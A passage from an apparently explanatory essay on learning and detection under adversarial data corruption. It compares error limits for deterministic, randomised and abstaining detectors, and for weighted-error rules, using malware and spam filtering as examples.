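An adversary does more damage if it can see the sample and choose which examples to alter. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) proved that the unavoidable error is then 2α. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 examples are copies of one file, and two possible rules disagree only about that file. With α = 10%, the adversary relabels 100 of the copies. The training set then has 100 copies under each label whichever rule is correct, so a deterministic classifier may be wrong on 20% of inputs. This matches the 2α limit for replacement, where the attacker also moves the training set to the midpoint between two sources.

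### What a randomised classifier gains

In the last row of the installer table, tossing a coin halves the worst error rate. Kearns and Li remark that all their results also hold for classifiers that flip coins, but the table is a counterexample for this result. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, found the best error rates that randomised classifiers can achieve. Like the rates for deterministic classifiers, these count all mistakes together.

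| What the adversary does | Deterministic | Randomised | At α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies a random share α | α/(1 − α) | ½ · α/(1 − α) | 11.1% and 5.6% |
| Alters a share α of its choice | 2α | 1.5α | 20% and 15% |
| The same, but the learner knows how common each input is | 2α | α | 20% and 10% |
| Changes only labels, for a share α of its choice | 2α | α | 20% and 10% |

Blanc's method for the first row has to work without knowing which examples are genuine. It looks for one classifier that does well for every set of genuine examples that some rule could explain. In effect, for every possible rule, the classifier must satisfy

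$$\text{expected errors on examples that agree with the rule}\ \le\ \tfrac12\times\text{number of examples that contradict it}.$$

Only fakes can contradict the correct rule, so at most αn of the n training examples contradict it. The classifier then makes at most αn/2 expected errors on the (1 − α)n genuine examples, which gives the rate in the table. In the installer example, with 1,000 examples under each label, each rule contradicts 200 examples, and the coin is wrong, on average, on 100 of the examples that agree with that rule.

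Blanc uses a minimax argument to show that such a classifier exists. It is enough to show that whenever an opponent draws the correct rule at random from a known distribution, some classifier satisfies the condition on average. With probability 16/19, one such classifier draws seven rules from the distribution and takes a majority vote. Otherwise, it follows a single drawn rule. If the rules are evenly split on a file, the classifier accepts it half the time. If 75% of the probability is on rules that call the file legitimate, the classifier accepts it about 90% of the time.

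The algorithm starts with any rule, then repeatedly finds the rule for which the current classifier most violates the condition and shifts some weight towards that rule. Each round amounts to finding the rule that best fits a reweighted training set, which is a standard task in machine learning but can be slow for complicated classes of rules.

Barni and Tondi's detector also considers every possible set of genuine samples, but it accepts if any of them fits the test data. Blanc's classifier compromises between them.

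When the adversary chooses which examples to alter, the error rises to 1.5α because the adversary can also hide how common an input is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 examples are copies of file A, 100 are copies of file B, and the rest are all different. With α = 10%, the adversary replaces 99 copies of B with wrongly labelled copies of A, and gives the last copy of B the wrong label. The training data now contains about as many A's under each label, so the learner is wrong on A half the time, which adds 5 percentage points to the error. B appears only once, so the learner can't distinguish it from any other rare file, and getting B wrong adds another 10 points.

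A learner who knew that B makes up 10% of real inputs would notice that B was almost missing. Blanc proves that this knowledge lowers the error to α, and that a clean sample of unlabelled inputs can replace it. A malware vendor might therefore benefit from a random sample of customers' files, even without knowing which are malicious, provided the attacker cannot influence the sample. But the sample must be somewhat larger than the labelled training set, and Blanc leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can reach this error rate.

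In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found a large difference between learners that know the input distribution and learners that must work for every distribution.

### Why this does not rescue a strict limit

Randomising divides the error between look-alike worlds, and a strict false-positive limit dictates how to divide it. In the installer example, if the detector flags u with probability d, the false-positive rate in the u-world is d × 11.1%, and the miss rate in the w-world is (1 − d) × 11.1%. Hence

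$$P_{\text{fp}}(u\text{-world})+P_{\text{fn}}(w\text{-world})=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

An even split gives 5.6% each. With φ = 0.5%, the detector may flag u at most 4.5% of the time, so it misses at least 10.6% of attacks in the w-world. Always accepting both installers would miss 11.1%, so randomising reduces misses by only half a percentage point.

A defender could relax the limit to 5.6%, but each extra percentage point of false positives removes only one point of misses, and legitimate files are usually far more common than malicious ones. If one file in a thousand is malicious, each extra point wrongly flags about 10,000 legitimate files per million scanned and catches ten more malicious ones. This is worthwhile only if a miss does about a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm.

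Randomising helps even less when the detector judges a long sequence as a whole. Only a ninth of the legitimate files are in doubt in the installer example, but every sequence with 50% ones is in doubt in the earlier coin worlds, so a detector that chooses between the two answers with equal probability is wrong half the time.

An attacker can also exploit the randomness by resubmitting a file. If the detector makes a new random choice for each submission and accepts half the time, the attacker needs two attempts on average. Blanc shows that, when no single input is common, the learner can fix the random choice for each input in advance with little loss of accuracy. Resubmitting the same file then gives the same result, but a slightly altered file may get a new random choice.

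### Letting the detector abstain

A detector could abstain when the test data show signs of tampering, instead of guessing. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* studies this for settings such as medical diagnosis and partly self-driving vehicles, where a person can take over. The detector is designed with both sources known, and an adversary may replace a share α of the test samples. A wrong decision always counts as an error, but abstaining counts as one only when there is no adversary.

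The best detector decides for X if the test data are within a divergence $\lambda_X$ of X, decides for Y if they are within $\lambda_Y$ of Y, and otherwise abstains. The two regions must not overlap. On clean data, the probability of failing to recognise X then shrinks at rate $\lambda_X$, and the probability of failing to recognise Y at rate $\lambda_Y$. If the adversary can choose which samples to replace, the probability of mistaking X for Y shrinks at the rate

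$$\min_{P,R}\,D(R\|P_X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(P\|P_Y)\le\lambda_Y,\quad \mathrm{TV}(P,R)\le\alpha .$$

Here R is the distribution of the genuine sequence and P is what the adversary turns it into. A similar formula covers mistaking Y for X. The same detector achieves the best possible rate for both mistakes, so the defender faces no further trade-off between them after choosing $\lambda_X$ and $\lambda_Y$.

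The gain can be large. Suppose X emits 70% ones, Y emits 30%, and α is 0.2. The adversary can make both sources look like 50% ones, so a detector that must always decide cannot tell them apart. A detector that may abstain can do so on such data, and the adversary can then cause a wrong decision only by making one source's data look like the other's uncorrupted data. With $\lambda_X$ and $\lambda_Y$ near zero, the probability of a wrong decision falls at a rate of 0.126 bits per symbol. In this limit, wrong decisions stay exponentially rare for any α below 0.4, compared with 0.2 for a detector that must decide.

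Making failures on clean data rarer weakens this protection, because it enlarges the regions in which the detector decides. If $\lambda_X$ and $\lambda_Y$ are both 0.05, the rate falls from 0.126 to about 0.019 bits.

The adversary can still cause abstentions by changing a small share of the symbols. A detector that recognises 95% of clean 1,000-symbol sequences from X has to accept sequences in which about 67% to 73% of the symbols are ones. Turning 60 ones into zeros pushes nearly every sequence out of that range. The paper does not count these abstentions as errors, though it mentions a possible refinement in which the detector may abstain only if the corruption exceeds a given level.

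These results are for corrupted test data, and abstaining works less well when the training data are corrupted. In the example with 700 ones among 1,200 training symbols, a detector designed for clean training data accepts sequences with 54.2% to 62.4% ones, and a worst-case detector that allows for 200 fakes accepts 45.6% to 73.9%. A defender could accept sequences inside the narrow range, flag those outside the wide one, and send the rest to a person. If the training set is clean, about 5% of legitimate sequences go to review. If the attacker's data have 50% ones, fewer than 1% of the attacker's 1,000-symbol sequences pass without review, whereas the worst-case detector accepts more than 99% of them.

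But the normal source in that world emits 70% ones, so nearly all legitimate data go to review too. The same happens in the other world, where the normal source emits 50% ones. An attacker who adds 200 fakes can therefore overload the reviewers. If the attacker's own data have 58% ones, they match the corrupted training set and pass without review.

### Weighing the two errors

A defender could also drop the cap and minimise a weighted sum of the two errors. Tondi and colleagues call this the Bayesian game. As in their capped game, the attacker may edit data from X by up to Δ₀ per symbol and data from Y by up to Δ₁. With logarithms to base 2, the defender minimises

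$$P_{\text{fn}}+2^{an}P_{\text{fp}},$$

where a larger a puts more weight on false positives. For long sequences, the best rule is to flag if

$$\tilde D_{\Delta_0}(P_{\text{test}},P_X)-\tilde D_{\Delta_1}(P_{\text{test}},P_Y)>a .$$

Here $\tilde D_{\Delta}(P_{\text{test}},P)$ is the smallest divergence from P that the sequence could have had before edits of up to Δ per symbol. The rule therefore compares how well each source fits the data, allowing for tampering.

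Suppose again that X emits 70% ones and Y emits 30%, and that the attacker may change 5% of the symbols from X and 10% of those from Y. If the defender sets the loosest exponential cap on false positives, it accepts a sequence as coming from X when more than about 65% of its symbols are ones. The miss rate then falls at 0.194 bits per symbol, while the false-positive rate falls very slowly. With a = 0, the threshold is 52.5%, and both error rates fall at about 0.050 bits per symbol. The weighting changes the threshold, but no threshold would work in either game if the attacker's two limits added up to 40%.

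Unlike the capped rule, the Bayesian rule also requires knowing Y, so it does not suit a defender who wants to catch new kinds of attack.

Tondi and colleagues leave to future work the case where the training data is corrupted and the attacker alters data from both sources. Judging by the coin worlds, weighing the errors would probably not help much in that case. Suppose the detector flags data with 50% ones with probability d and data with 70% ones with probability d′. The errors add up to (1 − d) + d′ in one world and d + (1 − d′) in the other. These totals sum to 2, so the larger is at least 1, which is the total in each world if the detector accepts everything. If false positives weigh more than misses, accepting everything is the best worst-case choice. To do better, the defender would have to assign probabilities to the worlds and give up the guarantee in the less probable one.

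### Which uses suit which relaxation

Where false alarms do little harm, the simplest relaxation is to raise the false-alarm limit φ. For example, a website that asks for a code from the user's phone when a login looks odd can tolerate many false alarms. In the installer example, a limit of 11.1% would let the detector flag both kinds and miss nothing. How far the limit has to rise depends on how many kinds of input look alike. With eleven indistinguishable kinds, a corrupted fraction of 1% requires a limit of 10%.

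Abstaining suits a defender who handles few cases and can check them using information the attacker doesn't control. A bank that phones customers about doubtful payments is in this position, as long as it can handle a surge of calls when someone corrupts its records. A reviewer who sees only the same training data would have no advantage over the detector.

A randomised or weighted rule makes most sense when single mistakes matter little, both kinds of error do about the same harm, and examples of attacks are available. Spam filtering can come close to meeting these conditions, but malware scanning does not, because one missed file can do the damage and the attacker can keep submitting variants. A malware scanner also handles too many files for people to review, and its false alarms are harmful, so its designer has little to gain from any of these relaxations.
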